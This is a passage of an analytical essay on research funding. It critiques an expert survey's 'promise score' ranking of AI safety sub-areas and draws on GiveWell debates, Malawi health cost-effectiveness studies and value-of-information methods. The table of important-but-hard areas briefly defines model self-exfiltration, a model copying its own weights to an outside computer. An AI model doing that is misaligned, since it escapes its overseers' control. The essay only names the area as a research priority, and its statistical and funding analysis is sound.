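The promise score has no term for agreement, so agreement can raise a sub-area's rank only indirectly. Disagreement makes an average rating less reliable, which should help disputed sub-areas, because noisy estimates tend to reach the top of a ranking by luck. But ratings stop at 5, so a sub-area with several low ratings can't easily reach a high average.

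### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With 30 projects, the highest will average about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With 76, the number of sub-areas in the AI ranking, it will average about 2.4.

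The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the average disappointment falls to 0.54 if the three true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 if they are three units apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.00.) The chance of picking the best project rises from one in three to 73 percent at one unit apart and 98 percent at three. A funder can therefore be disappointed by a project that was still the right choice.

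If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The ranking goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, citing work by Denrell and Liu, makes this point and worries that it applies when donors compare AI safety research with cash transfers. It could also apply within the AI survey, where some averages come from three people and others from 16. The deworming estimate was also inflated and near the top of its list, although mistakes rather than noise put it there.

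### Pulling noisy scores towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how much the options vary that doesn't depend on that estimate. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the correction is:

corrected score = average score + w × (score − average score)

w = T² ÷ (T² + E²)

T is the standard deviation of the true values across the options, and E is the standard error of the score being corrected. If T and E are equal, the correction moves the score halfway to the average. If E is three times T, it moves the score nine-tenths of the way.

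The 76 promise scores average 13.7, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Some of that spread is noise, so suppose T is 2.5. The standard errors below come from the published variances, except the one for forecasting, which comes from the spread of ratings in the later ranking by Gekker and colleagues.

| Sub-area | Score | Standard error | w | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 21.25 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 16.7 |
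| Overseeing and monitoring LLM agents | 19.70 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 18.3 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 18.1 |

Forecasting drops from first of the three to last, but this depends on the borrowed spread. If the true spread among forecasting experts is half as large, forecasting's corrected score is about 19 and it stays first.

At the top of the list, the correction makes agreement count for more, because among areas with the same number of raters it lowers scores most where the raters disagree. It raises the scores of disputed areas that are below the average. For example, feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network that represent particular concepts, would rise from 10.86 to about 12.5.

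Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that charities can rarely make this correction properly. A company with years of records comparing forecasts with measured results can work out how far to trust a new forecast. Donors seldom have such records, and the analyst thinks that a guessed prior only makes a hunch look mathematical. The analyst suggests judging options with several models instead, and sees expert surveys as one way to do that.

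This objection applies only partly to the AI survey. The ratings show roughly how much scores vary and how noisy they are, so someone with the full data could estimate T instead of assuming it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that can do this. But that would correct only for which experts happened to reply. Correcting for mistakes the experts share would require knowing how much good past research did, which nobody has measured.

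### GiveWell's threshold

The best-known argument that the curse distorts real funding is about GiveWell, which recommends programmes whose estimated cost-effectiveness passes a threshold. In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, Haber (2022) argues that ignoring the uncertainty in those estimates favours uncertain programmes and weaker ones.

Noise in an estimate makes it more likely that a weak programme will pass a threshold or that a strong one will fail. Suppose the threshold is ten times the value of giving people cash, and two programmes are really worth eight times. The well-studied programme, whose estimate has a standard error of 1, has about a 2 percent chance of passing. The other, whose estimate has a standard error of 6, has a 37 percent chance. If both were worth twelve times the value of cash, the well-studied one would pass 98 percent of the time and the other only 63 percent.

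Haber proposed simulating the uncertainty in each estimate and judging programmes by a low result, such as the 20th percentile (the value that four out of five simulated results exceed). The essay was among the winners of a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work. GiveWell expected the contest entries to move money between programmes but probably not to change which charities it recommended. Another entry, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, suggested that correcting for the curse might change the rank of New Incentives, which pays families to vaccinate their children.

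One commenter, Karthik, thought Haber's demonstration exaggerated the harm by assuming that programmes' true values follow a bell curve. In Karthik's example, a programme at the 95th percentile of a bell curve is worth 3.5 units and one at the 99th 4.5, so a modest error could swap them. If a few programmes are vastly better than the rest, the two might be worth 7.5 and 17.5, and the same error would rarely matter. Haber replied that the bell curve was for convenience and that the proposed simulation doesn't need it.

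Karthik's objection does little to defend the AI ranking as published, because first and sixteenth place are only 4.25 points apart and the standard errors are often between 1 and 3 points. The benefits of research in these areas may differ much more than the scores do, but the experts' ratings don't show that.

GiveWell replied to Haber in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) that it already guards against most of the problem by discounting weak evidence before calculating cost-effectiveness. For instance, it multiplies the reported effect of deworming on adult income by 0.13 and the effect of vitamin A on child deaths by 0.74, but takes the well-tested effect of preventive malaria medicine more or less at face value. Judging programmes by the 20th percentile as well would penalise uncertain ones twice.

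GiveWell also found cases where it had trusted noisy data. To allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had reduced the estimated benefit of bednets by 59 percent in Chad but by only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. Results from the tests behind those figures often ranged from 0 to 100 percent within a single country. GiveWell concedes that it can't tell whether its discounts are the right size, because it never observes the true effects.

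The promise score has no such discount, so an average from three people counts as much as an average from 16.

### Why disagreement lowers an average

On a scale from 1 to 5, a high average leaves little room for dissent. Every rating x satisfies (5 − x)(x − 1) ≥ 0, because neither bracket can be negative. Multiplying out gives x² ≤ 6x − 5. If the ratings average m, their squares therefore average at most 6m − 5. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², so:

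variance ≤ 6m − 5 − m² = (5 − m)(m − 1)

The maximum variance of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale is 4 when the average is 3. It falls to 3 at an average of 4, 1.75 at 4.5 and zero at 5. Ratings reach the maximum only if everyone answers 1 or 5.

Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, describe the same limit for rating scales in general. The largest possible standard deviation is highest for averages in the middle of the scale and falls to zero at both ends, so a plot of the possible values looks like an umbrella. They cite Taylor and colleagues, who concluded that raw variances are a poor way to compare agreement between groups with different averages. O'Brien and colleagues used raw variances to list the sub-areas with the most and least agreement, which gave sub-areas with high averages an advantage in making the "most agreement" list.

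The limit keeps a seriously disputed area out of first place, but it allows more disagreement at lower ranks. Suppose six out of seven experts give an area a 5 on both questions and the seventh gives it a 1 on both. Each average is 4.43, so the promise score is 19.6, which would rank fifth. The variance for each question, calculated using O'Brien and colleagues' method, is 2.29, which would make this the third most disputed area in the survey.

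### The most agreed and most disputed areas

O'Brien and colleagues list the five sub-areas with the strongest agreement among experts, which rank 4th, 6th, 8th, 13th and 14th. All five are in the top 15, although the survey's text gives the number as four. The ten most disputed sub-areas rank between 26th and 71st.

Of the 76 ranked areas, 42 had at least five raters for each question, including every area on either list. The five areas that experts agreed on most are all among the seven highest-scoring of those 42. If agreement were unrelated to score, that would happen about once in 40,000 tries. Chance is still a poor explanation even though the true odds are less extreme, because the same people rated several areas.

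The limit on variance is also a poor explanation. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes an index that divides the variance of a set of ratings by the maximum variance possible for their average, with a small allowance for the number of raters. Dividing by the maximum makes it fair to compare an area that averages 4.25 with one that averages 3.33. The table applies that division to some of the tractability ratings.

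| Sub-area | Rank | Average tractability | Variance | Maximum variance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 8% |
| Overseeing and monitoring LLM agents | 4 | 4.22 | 0.44 | 2.82 | 16% |
| Evaluation methodology | 14 | 4.20 | 0.46 | 2.74 | 17% |
| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 3.67 | 1.87 | 4.27 | 44% |
| Datacenter security | 34 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 4.45 | 51% |
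| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.33 | 2.97 | 4.24 | 70% |

Across the five most agreed areas, the share runs from 8 to 17 percent. Across the ten most disputed, it runs from 29 to 70 percent. The experts on monitoring and evaluation could have disagreed about six times as much, measured by variance, without changing their averages. (For importance, the index breaks down in two of the agreed areas. Nine people who average 4.67, for example, can't include anyone who answered 1, so the calculated maximum is out of reach.)

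O'Neill also gives a benchmark of 2, the variance expected if people picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random. Averaged over the two questions, three of the disputed areas exceed it: verifiable architectures (2.80), feature and circuit analysis (2.56) and datacenter security (2.21). Variance this high suggests that the raters fell into opposing camps.

The curse may still affect the survey, mostly through areas near the top of the list that had few raters. If experts are split evenly between 5 and 1, three of them will sometimes all answer 5 by luck, which produces a perfect average and looks like agreement. With 16 raters, the chance that all of them answer 5 is one in 65,536. Unanimity among three people is therefore weak evidence that the field agrees, but the near-unanimity about detecting hidden capabilities probably reflects a real consensus among the kind of people who replied.

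### Do experts agree because these areas are better?

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that some research is clearly worth funding and experts can see it. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the areas with strong agreement tend to have well-defined objectives and a clear way to carry them out. Nearly everyone would rate such an area highly, and it would deserve its rank.

The interpretability ratings offer some support for the idea that the score favours areas experts agree on. Between six and eight people, probably mostly the same ones, rated each of three sub-areas. They largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods deserved funding, and that sub-area ranked 13th. They split over feature and circuit analysis, which ranked 60th, and over the field's foundations, which ranked 55th. If they had agreed on the first only because they were agreeable raters, they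 should have agreed on all three.

But experts can agree for reasons largely unrelated to how much good the research would do. The tractability statement favours measurable progress, and people who build measurements can promise that more safely than most. The raters may also agree because they had similar training and read the same papers.

Respondents' loyalty to their own fields could also produce this pattern. People chose which categories to rate, so most areas probably had some raters who work on them. If those people usually rate their own area highly, a weak area will get high ratings from them and low ones from everyone else, and experts will rarely agree that an area is bad. This fits the published list, where none of the five areas with the most agreement has an average below 4. But the published variances cover only 15 areas, so the list may leave out low-ranked areas with fairly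 strong agreement.

The ratings therefore support a limited version of the charge. Areas that experts agree on do rank higher, by more than the scale requires, probably at least partly because experts think better of them. Agreement among the experts does not establish whether they are right.

### When a divided panel is the better bet

Even if every expert is honest and well informed, averaging their ratings can rank a better area lower. Suppose each step on the importance scale means ten times more harm prevented, so that ratings of 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. Half of the experts give area A a 5 for importance, and half give it a 1. All of them give area B a 4. Both areas have a tractability of 4.

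| | Average importance | Promise score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A (half 5, half 1) | 3 | 12 | about 5,000 |
| Area B (all 4) | 4 | 16 | 1,000 |

Area B has the higher promise score, but a funder who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should expect area A to prevent five times as much harm.

The steps don't have to be that large for A to come out ahead. If each is worth twice the one below it, A averages 8.5 and B gets 8. The two tie at a factor of about 1.84. With equal steps, which the promise score assumes, B is better.

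Something similar could happen with real ratings. Judging by the average and variance, 12 of the 16 people who rated the tractability of detecting hidden capabilities must have given it a 4, and the other four a 5. Verifiable architectures had a lower average rating, but five of its 12 raters gave it a 5. If each step on the scale meant ten times as much progress, the average values would be 3,250 for detecting hidden capabilities and about 4,270 for verifiable architectures, so verifiable architectures would rank as more tractable. If each step only doubled the progress, detecting hidden capabilities would stay ahead, with an average of 10 against 8.4. The order changes when each step multiplies progress by somewhere between three and four.

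In these calculations, a 5 means more value than a 4, but the expert who gave the 5 may only have been surer of the same benefit. Suppose a 5 means the expert is 95 percent sure that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk, a 4 means 75 percent sure, and a 1 means 5 percent sure. Area A then averages 50 percent and area B averages 75 percent, so B deserves its higher rank.

The example also fails if the optimists are biased. Suppose the experts who gave A a 5 work on it themselves and would otherwise have given it a 4. A's average value then drops to about 500, half of B's. If they would have praised their own field whatever its merits, their ratings are uninformative and the best remaining estimate is the sceptics' 1.

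A funder who can't tell whether the optimists are biased can calculate how likely they must be to be right for A to be the better bet. With tenfold steps, the chance must be above about 10 percent, because 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. With steps that double, it must be above 47 percent. In a young field, a funder might reasonably give a minority view a 10 percent chance, but 47 percent is much harder to justify when the people who hold the view are judging their own work. This assumes that the funder cares only about expected value, and it is an open question whether research funders should.

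Replacing the ratings with these values before averaging wouldn't be a safe fix. With tenfold steps, an area that gets one 5 and nine 1s averages just over 1,000, slightly more than an area that all ten experts rate 4. Across 76 areas, the top of the list would fill up with areas that happened to get a 5 from one enthusiastic expert, and the optimizer's curse would be far worse than it is under the promise score.

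## Whether the score favours narrow areas

The sub-areas that experts agree on mostly involve testing and monitoring, and a critic might say that they rank highly because they are small jobs. Here, a sub-area is narrow if it covers a small share of the whole problem. A narrow sub-area need not be concrete, with a clear goal and a way to measure progress, and experts need not agree about it. Tamper-proof casings for hardware are narrow and concrete, but they are among the ten most disputed sub-areas in the survey. Multi-agent security is broad, with six lines of research in its description, yet experts agreed more about only one other sub-area.

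### Three bed net programmes

Ochalek, Revill and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting the development of a health benefits package in Malawi*, ranked 67 interventions for the country's health ministry. Three of the interventions supplied insecticide-treated bed nets to different groups of people.

| Who gets the nets | Cost per DALY averted | DALYs averted | Rank by cost per DALY | Rank by net DALYs averted |
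|---|---|---|---|---|
| All households that need them | $13 | 228,000 | 33rd | 8th |
| Pregnant women | $13 | 50,000 | 34th | 30th |
| Children under five | $13 | 17,000 | 35th | 41st |

Net DALYs averted are the DALYs that a programme averts minus those that the same money could avert elsewhere in the health system, at an estimated $61 per DALY. For household nets, the result is 180,000. Arnold and colleagues also use these programmes to show how much a ratio leaves out, but the figures they give as costs per DALY ($33, $34 and $35) are the programmes' places in the ranking.

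Other interventions moved even further. Managing obstructed labour rose from 30th by cost per DALY to second by net DALYs. A preventive antibiotic for children came first by cost per DALY, because it saves money, but 36th by net DALYs.

A table of ratios therefore ignores size, which is different from favouring small programmes. Malawi's own budget figures imply a higher cost for the nets, about $60 per DALY for each group. At that price, $1 million would supply all the under-fives and avert 17,000 DALYs. Spent on a fraction of the households, it would avert about 16,600. A donor with $1 million has little reason to care which programme is bigger, but a donor with $10 million would run out of under-fives. (At $60 per DALY, the nets would also lose almost all of their net benefit, so their ranks in the last column depend on the $13 figure.)

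Ranking by total benefit has the opposite problem, because listing two programmes as one can raise their rank. Tuberculosis treatment for adults and for children came fourth and fifth by net DALYs, but would have come third as a single programme with the same total benefit. Economists still want the total as well as the ratio. Blomquist (2025), in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, endorses a warning in draft US guidance that benefit–cost ratios give little information about net benefits.

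### Cutting a problem into parts

The promise score is more like a ratio than a total, because its tractability statement refers to a fixed amount of money. If its two factors were real quantities, splitting a problem into parts would not change the score.

Suppose that solving a whole problem would do 100 units of good, and that $10 million would solve 5 percent of it. The grant does 100 × 0.05 = 5 units of good. Now cut the problem into five equal parts. Each part is worth only 20 units, but the same $10 million solves 25 percent of it, so the grant still does 20 × 0.25 = 5 units of good. For a problem worth V, of which the grant solves a share s, cutting it into n equal parts gives:

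(V ÷ n) × (n × s) = V × s

The three-factor method used by 80,000 Hours gives the same result through a different calculation. A fifth of the problem has a fifth of the scale. Doubling the money spent on that part solves the same share of it as doubling total spending would solve of the whole problem, so its solvability doesn't change. But the part has a fifth of the existing spending, which makes it five times as neglected. On the organisation's logarithmic scales, it loses 1.4 points for scale and gains 1.4 for neglectedness.

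This works only if the benefit rises in proportion to the money spent and if work on one part doesn't affect the others. *Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation* (Rao, Nkhoma and colleagues, 2024) lists the same two assumptions among the limitations of Malawi's net DALY figures.

If returns diminish, spending $10 million on one part might solve only 15 percent of it, which is worth 3 units. Spending the same money on the easiest work in all five parts would still be worth 5 units. The product of importance and tractability, if calculated correctly, would then be higher for the broad version.

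Parts that share facilities can also look worse when analysts cost them separately. *How can we evaluate the cost-effectiveness of health system strengthening* (Hauck, Morton and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example in which 6,000 circumcision patients and 9,500 trauma patients share facilities with fixed costs of $7.5 million. Circumcision costs $98 per QALY and trauma care $197. If each service had to cover the $7.5 million alone, circumcision would cost about $207 per QALY and trauma care about $258. Real savings from sharing may be smaller, because most of the studies Hauck and colleagues reviewed found little or none in existing hospitals and health centres.

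Narrow problems nevertheless tend to rank well. 80,000 Hours says this is because people choose them carefully. Combating malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with that finding, but warns that comparing a broad problem with a narrow one can mislead, and that a motivated person could change a problem's score by redefining it.

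A recent model of Malawi's health system shows how much cost-effectiveness can vary between the parts of a package. *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control* (Mangal, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares a broad package of extra staff and medical supplies with expanded programmes for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The broad package cost $29.57 per DALY averted and the three disease programmes together cost $130.03, not counting management and outreach. But extra supplies alone cost $3.18 per DALY and extra staff $112.03. Among the disease programmes, tuberculosis saved money, while malaria cost $243.32 and HIV $382.18. In a list of the five parts, tuberculosis and supplies would rightly come first, HIV would come last, and neither package would appear.

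### How an agreement scale upsets the balance

Ratings of agreement don't have to fall and rise in proportion, as the quantities in the formula do. Suppose experts give the whole problem a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability, because $10 million would solve very little of it. Its promise score is 10. Solving one of the problem's five parts might still significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, so experts give each part a 4 for importance. They also give each part a 4 for tractability, because $10 million would solve a quarter of it, so each part has a promise score of 16.

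A grant does 5 units of good in every case, but in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, a score of 10 would rank 64th and a score of 16 would tie for 19th. Anyone who wanted more money for a field could get five entries into the top quarter of the list by describing the field in more detail.

The advantage depends on how much the importance rating falls. If it falls by one point whenever tractability rises by one, the new score is:

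(I − 1) × (T + 1) = I × T + (I − T − 1)

Splitting then raises the score only if importance exceeded tractability by more than one point. A problem rated 4 and 4 would go from 16 to 15. Only six of the 76 ranked sub-areas meet this condition, and five of them concern security. Supply chain security, for example, would go from 13.71 to 14.28. Splitting would have a large effect across the survey only if respondents raised their tractability ratings for small topics by more than they lowered their importance ratings.

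### Datacenter security and its parts

One sub-area in the survey, datacenter security, can be compared with its own parts. Its description mentions secure enclaves (protected areas inside a chip), anomaly detection, supply chain checks and encrypted computation, each of which also belongs to a narrower sub-area in the same category. Six or seven people answered each question, probably mostly the same people.

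| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 | 34th |
| Confidential computing (secure enclaves) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23rd |
| Continuous monitoring and threat detection | 3.86 | 3.71 | 14.33 | 33rd |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41st |
| Chips for computing on encrypted data | 3.57 | 3.00 | 10.71 | 61st |

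The four parts of datacenter security average 4.14 for importance, the same as the area as a whole, and 3.29 for tractability, slightly below the whole area's score. Two of the parts rank above the whole area and two rank below it.

These ratings show half of the predicted bias. Importance ratings didn't fall as topics got narrower, and respondents even rated two parts of datacenter security as more important than the whole, although solving part of a problem can't prevent more harm than solving all of it. But tractability ratings didn't rise, so the narrower topics didn't score higher overall. Seven respondents are too few to settle whether the score favours narrow areas, especially since they disagreed sharply about datacenter security as a whole.

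A second comparison gives a similar result. Defending against poisoning and backdoors, which means stopping attackers from hiding harmful behaviour in a model, ranked 36th. Detecting modified models or poisoned data, which is only part of that defence, ranked 52nd. It was rated less tractable, at 3.00 against 3.75, although different people may have rated the two areas.

The wider ranking doesn't correspond to breadth either. O'Brien and colleagues don't measure breadth, so readers have to judge it from the descriptions. Besides multi-agent security (8th), the broad topics near the top include safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions (11th), which ranges from coordinated strategies to failures that many AI agents share. Narrow topics near the bottom include retrieval-augmented pre-training (66th), which lets a model look up documents while it learns, and reinforcement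 learning from AI feedback (69th), which trains one model on another's judgements.

Some narrow topics were rated more tractable than important, which is the pattern needed for the product to be fair. Retrieval-augmented pre-training averaged 3.75 for tractability but only 2.60 for importance, so respondents evidently thought that money would bring progress on something that mattered little. Other narrow topics ranked near the top, including tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge (2nd) and of cyberattack skills (5th).

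Measurability explains the results better than size does. In the category on cybersecurity for AI models, respondents rated the tractability of quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI at 4.25 on average. The other five sub-areas, which are about protecting models, averaged between 2.67 and 3.25. Quantifying all those threats isn't obviously a smaller task than, say, protecting one model's encryption keys, but it more readily produces the "measurable advancements" mentioned in the tractability statement.

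The way the list divides a field still affects how the results look. Cyber evaluations ranked 5th and quantifying cyber threats 9th. They belong to different categories, but both involve testing what AI can do in a cyberattack, and O'Brien and colleagues cite the same report as example work for both. Supply chain security, by contrast, is a single sub-area that covers firmware, software libraries and development practices. O'Brien and colleagues observe that six of the top ten sub-areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities, but that count depends partly on how finely they divided evaluation. Merging or splitting entries could change it even if no expert's opinion changed.

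### Nine areas rated important but hard

O'Brien and colleagues list nine sub-areas that averaged at least 4 for importance but much less for tractability. (Their summary says eight.)

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Gap | Rank by promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 44th |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 | 41st |
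| Understanding LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 12th |
| Preventing model self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 58th |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 31st |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 | 23rd |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 52nd |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 39th |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 0.78 | 47th |

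Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its weights, the numbers it learns in training, to an outside computer. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding out what a model has learned that doesn't appear in its answers. Iterated distillation and amplification uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into simpler tasks that people can check.

Some of these sub-areas are broad, such as supply chain integrity. Others are narrow, such as iterated distillation and amplification, which is a single training method, and eliciting latent knowledge, which is close to a single question. The survey's terms count against expensive or slow work, regardless of how much of the problem it covers.

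O'Brien and colleagues accepted this deliberately and published the list of nine areas so that funders with more money or patience wouldn't overlook them.

This reply works well for a funder with $10 million, who should avoid work that sum can't advance. Two years may also be a sensible limit. O'Brien and colleagues quote company leaders who expected AI to match people across many kinds of work within two to five years, and a safety method that took ten years would be too late for those systems. It would then be fair to rank an area lower for its low tractability.

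Short deadlines can also steer money away from better projects. Mangal and colleagues argue that large sums went to disease programmes instead of staff and supplies partly because donors had short funding cycles and preferred quick, measurable results. In their model, spending on staff and supplies averted more DALYs and cost less. No comparable figures exist for AI safety, so nobody can say whether supply chain security is also a neglected but better use of money.

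### If the budget were $100 million

The list of nine identifies areas where $10 million is unlikely to achieve much, but it doesn't show where $100 million would. An expert might rate an area's tractability low because the work costs more than $10 million, because it takes longer than two years, or because nobody knows how to do it. Supply chain security may mostly need money. A new kind of chip takes years to design and manufacture, however large the grant. Researchers may lack a good idea for eliciting latent knowledge, and a tenfold budget might not produce one.

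A larger sum could change the ranking substantially. If $100 million raised access control's tractability rating from 2.75 to 4.25, its score would be 4.75 × 4.25 = 20.19, tying for third on the current list. Supply chain integrity and confidential computing, at the same 4.25 rating, would each score about 19.4, enough for fifth. The current leaders have less room to rise because their tractability ratings are already above 4.

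Changing the figure in the statement wouldn't be enough, though, because nearly every expert might agree that $100 million would bring significant advances in nearly every area. If all the tractability ratings reached 5, the promise score would be five times the importance rating. Access control would rank joint third, but a funder would learn nothing about where money would achieve the most.

A funder with $100 million can also make ten grants of $10 million. Fifteen sub-areas averaged at least 4 on both questions, which suggests the funder could spend about $150 million this way before turning to harder problems. Some of those areas overlap, and there may not be enough researchers to do all the work at once. Still, to be the better choice, a single $100 million programme has to achieve more than ten good $10 million programmes combined.

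$10 million for one sub-area is generous by the field's standards. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered $40 million across 21 research areas, or less than $2 million each if divided evenly. A government agency could spend far more on one problem, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments take on supply chain security and access control for that reason. DARPA announced a research programme in 2026 that covers three areas, one of which is interpretability, and this includes eliciting latent knowledge.

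To advise such an agency, a survey could ask what share of a problem $10 million would solve in two years and what share $100 million would solve in five. Suppose the answers were 10 and 20 percent for one area, and 1 and 30 percent for another. If solving either problem would do the same amount of good, the first area would be the better use of $10 million and the second the better use of $100 million. Each category already took respondents about ten minutes, so the survey could ask the extra question only about sub-areas they had rated at least 4 for importance. An expert who doubts that a problem matters has little reason to work out what $100 million would do for it.

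## Whether research funders should prefer predictable areas

The survey of AI safety research had no question about outcome variance, the spread of results that the same money could produce, but variance can still affect the ratings. Experts who think an area would fail nine times out of ten will probably disagree that $10 million "would lead to" significant advances, however large the one success might be. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately favoured near-term contributions over "grand-challenge"-style bets.

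Whether preferring predictable areas is a mistake depends on how much the funder can adjust its spending as results come in. A donor who pays for bed nets can't tell which children would otherwise have caught malaria, so the donor has little to adjust. Over thousands of households the luck evens out, and the average benefit per net is what counts. A research funder, by contrast, can often see after a year that a project isn't making progress and spend the rest of the money on something else.

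### Stopping failures early

Suppose area A is certain to produce 10 units of good for $10 million. Area B has a 10 percent chance of producing 150 units for the same money and otherwise produces nothing, so it averages 15 units. A funder who must commit the whole sum at once and cares only about the average should choose B, even though it will probably produce nothing.

Now suppose the first $1 million spent on B shows whether it will work. If B will work, the funder spends the other $9 million on it and gets 150 units. Otherwise, the funder spends the $9 million on A and gets 9 units.

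0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 9 = 23.1

The option to stop raises the average from 15 to 23.1. It adds nothing to A, because there is nothing to find out about A.

Spending the first million on B can be worthwhile even when B averages less than A. If B's chance of success is 5 percent, committing to it averages only 7.5 units, but starting with B and switching to A if it fails averages 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 9 = 16.05. A funder who can stop should therefore start with B whenever its chance of success is above about 0.7 percent, while one who can't stop needs a chance above 6.7 percent.

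In economics, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. If the funder could learn for free whether B would succeed, the average result would be 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 10 = 24 units, 9 more than from funding B without knowing. Those 9 units are the value of perfect information, the most that any test of B could add. The $1 million trial adds 8.1 units because a failed trial leaves less money for A.

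A trial is worth less if its result comes late or may be wrong. If the funder learned the truth only after spending $8 million, the average would be 16.8. If the $1 million trial were right 80 percent of the time, the average would be about 18.7. A trial no better than a coin toss would leave the average at 15.

Some public funders already adjust projects after funding them. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) describes ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, whose staff can end, shrink or expand a project. Most public programmes leave researchers alone after making a grant. The paper reports that ARPA-E projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than others that ended up the same size. That suggests staff were mostly cutting weak projects, although losing money halfway through could also make a decent project look weak.

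### The value of information in health research

Health economists have calculated the value of information for real studies. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, tried the method on six decisions facing NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to provide. The value of perfect information ranged from £2.8 million to £865 million. The lowest figure was for a new way of preparing cervical screening samples, and Claxton and colleagues concluded that more research on it shouldn't be a priority. The highest was for drugs to prevent blocked arteries in people who had already had a stroke.

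Uncertainty makes research valuable only when the findings could change a decision. Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research to support research prioritisation*, illustrate this with an invented programme that costs $450,000, enough to avert 1,500 DALYs elsewhere in the health system. The programme averts 1,868 DALYs on average, so a ministry should fund it. The best guess is that 10 percent of patients respond to the treatment, but if fewer than about 7 percent do, the money would avert more DALYs elsewhere. A study could prevent that mistake. Given how likely the mistake is, the expected benefit of preventing it is 59 DALYs, so a funder should pay at most $17,800 for the study. Few clinical studies cost that little. If the programme were worth funding at every plausible response rate, the study would be worth nothing, even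 if the true rate were very uncertain.

Woods and colleagues then applied the method to HIV self-testing in Malawi. On the evidence they used, starting the programme without more research would avert a net 108,400 DALYs on average, but there was a one in three chance that it would diagnose too few people to be worthwhile. They considered a three-year study of how many people the programme would diagnose and a one-year study of its cost. The table shows how many extra DALYs each study would avert.

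| When the ministry acts | Diagnosis study (3 years) | Cost study (1 year) |
|---|---|---|
| If the results were available at once | 41,700 | 89,400 |
| Start self-testing now and run the study alongside | 12,400 | 66,400 |
| Wait for the results before starting | −19,900 | 67,000 |

The harm from waiting three years for the diagnosis study would outweigh the benefit of the better decision. The results also depend on what else the money could buy. Woods and colleagues assumed that $500 spent elsewhere would avert one DALY. With an alternative estimate of $138 per DALY, self-testing wouldn't be worthwhile even under optimistic assumptions, and neither study would have any value.

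These methods are still unusual. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, wrote that experts and other interested parties mostly set health research priorities by consensus, which can lack transparency and give special interests too much influence. Five years later, Woods and colleagues found that funders still didn't routinely use this kind of evidence in their decisions. The AI survey is a more transparent version of the consensus approach. To calculate the value of a first $1 million in one of its sub-areas, a funder would also need to know the chance of success, how soon anyone could recognise success, and what the remaining money would achieve elsewhere.

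Most of the survey's top-ranked areas produce information, so their value depends on whether that information changes decisions. A test for dangerous abilities, for example, prevents harm only if a bad result would make a company or government act differently.

### The case for betting on hits

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued for "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. It considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths equal to one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. That comparison supports only indifference between safe grants and long shots, so the case for favouring long shots depends on the further claim that the biggest successes in philanthropy have tended to come from them.

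Open Philanthropy's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries. That research helped start the Green Revolution, which by a common estimate saved more than a billion people from starvation. Another example is Katharine McCormick, who according to one history was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks, because they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience.

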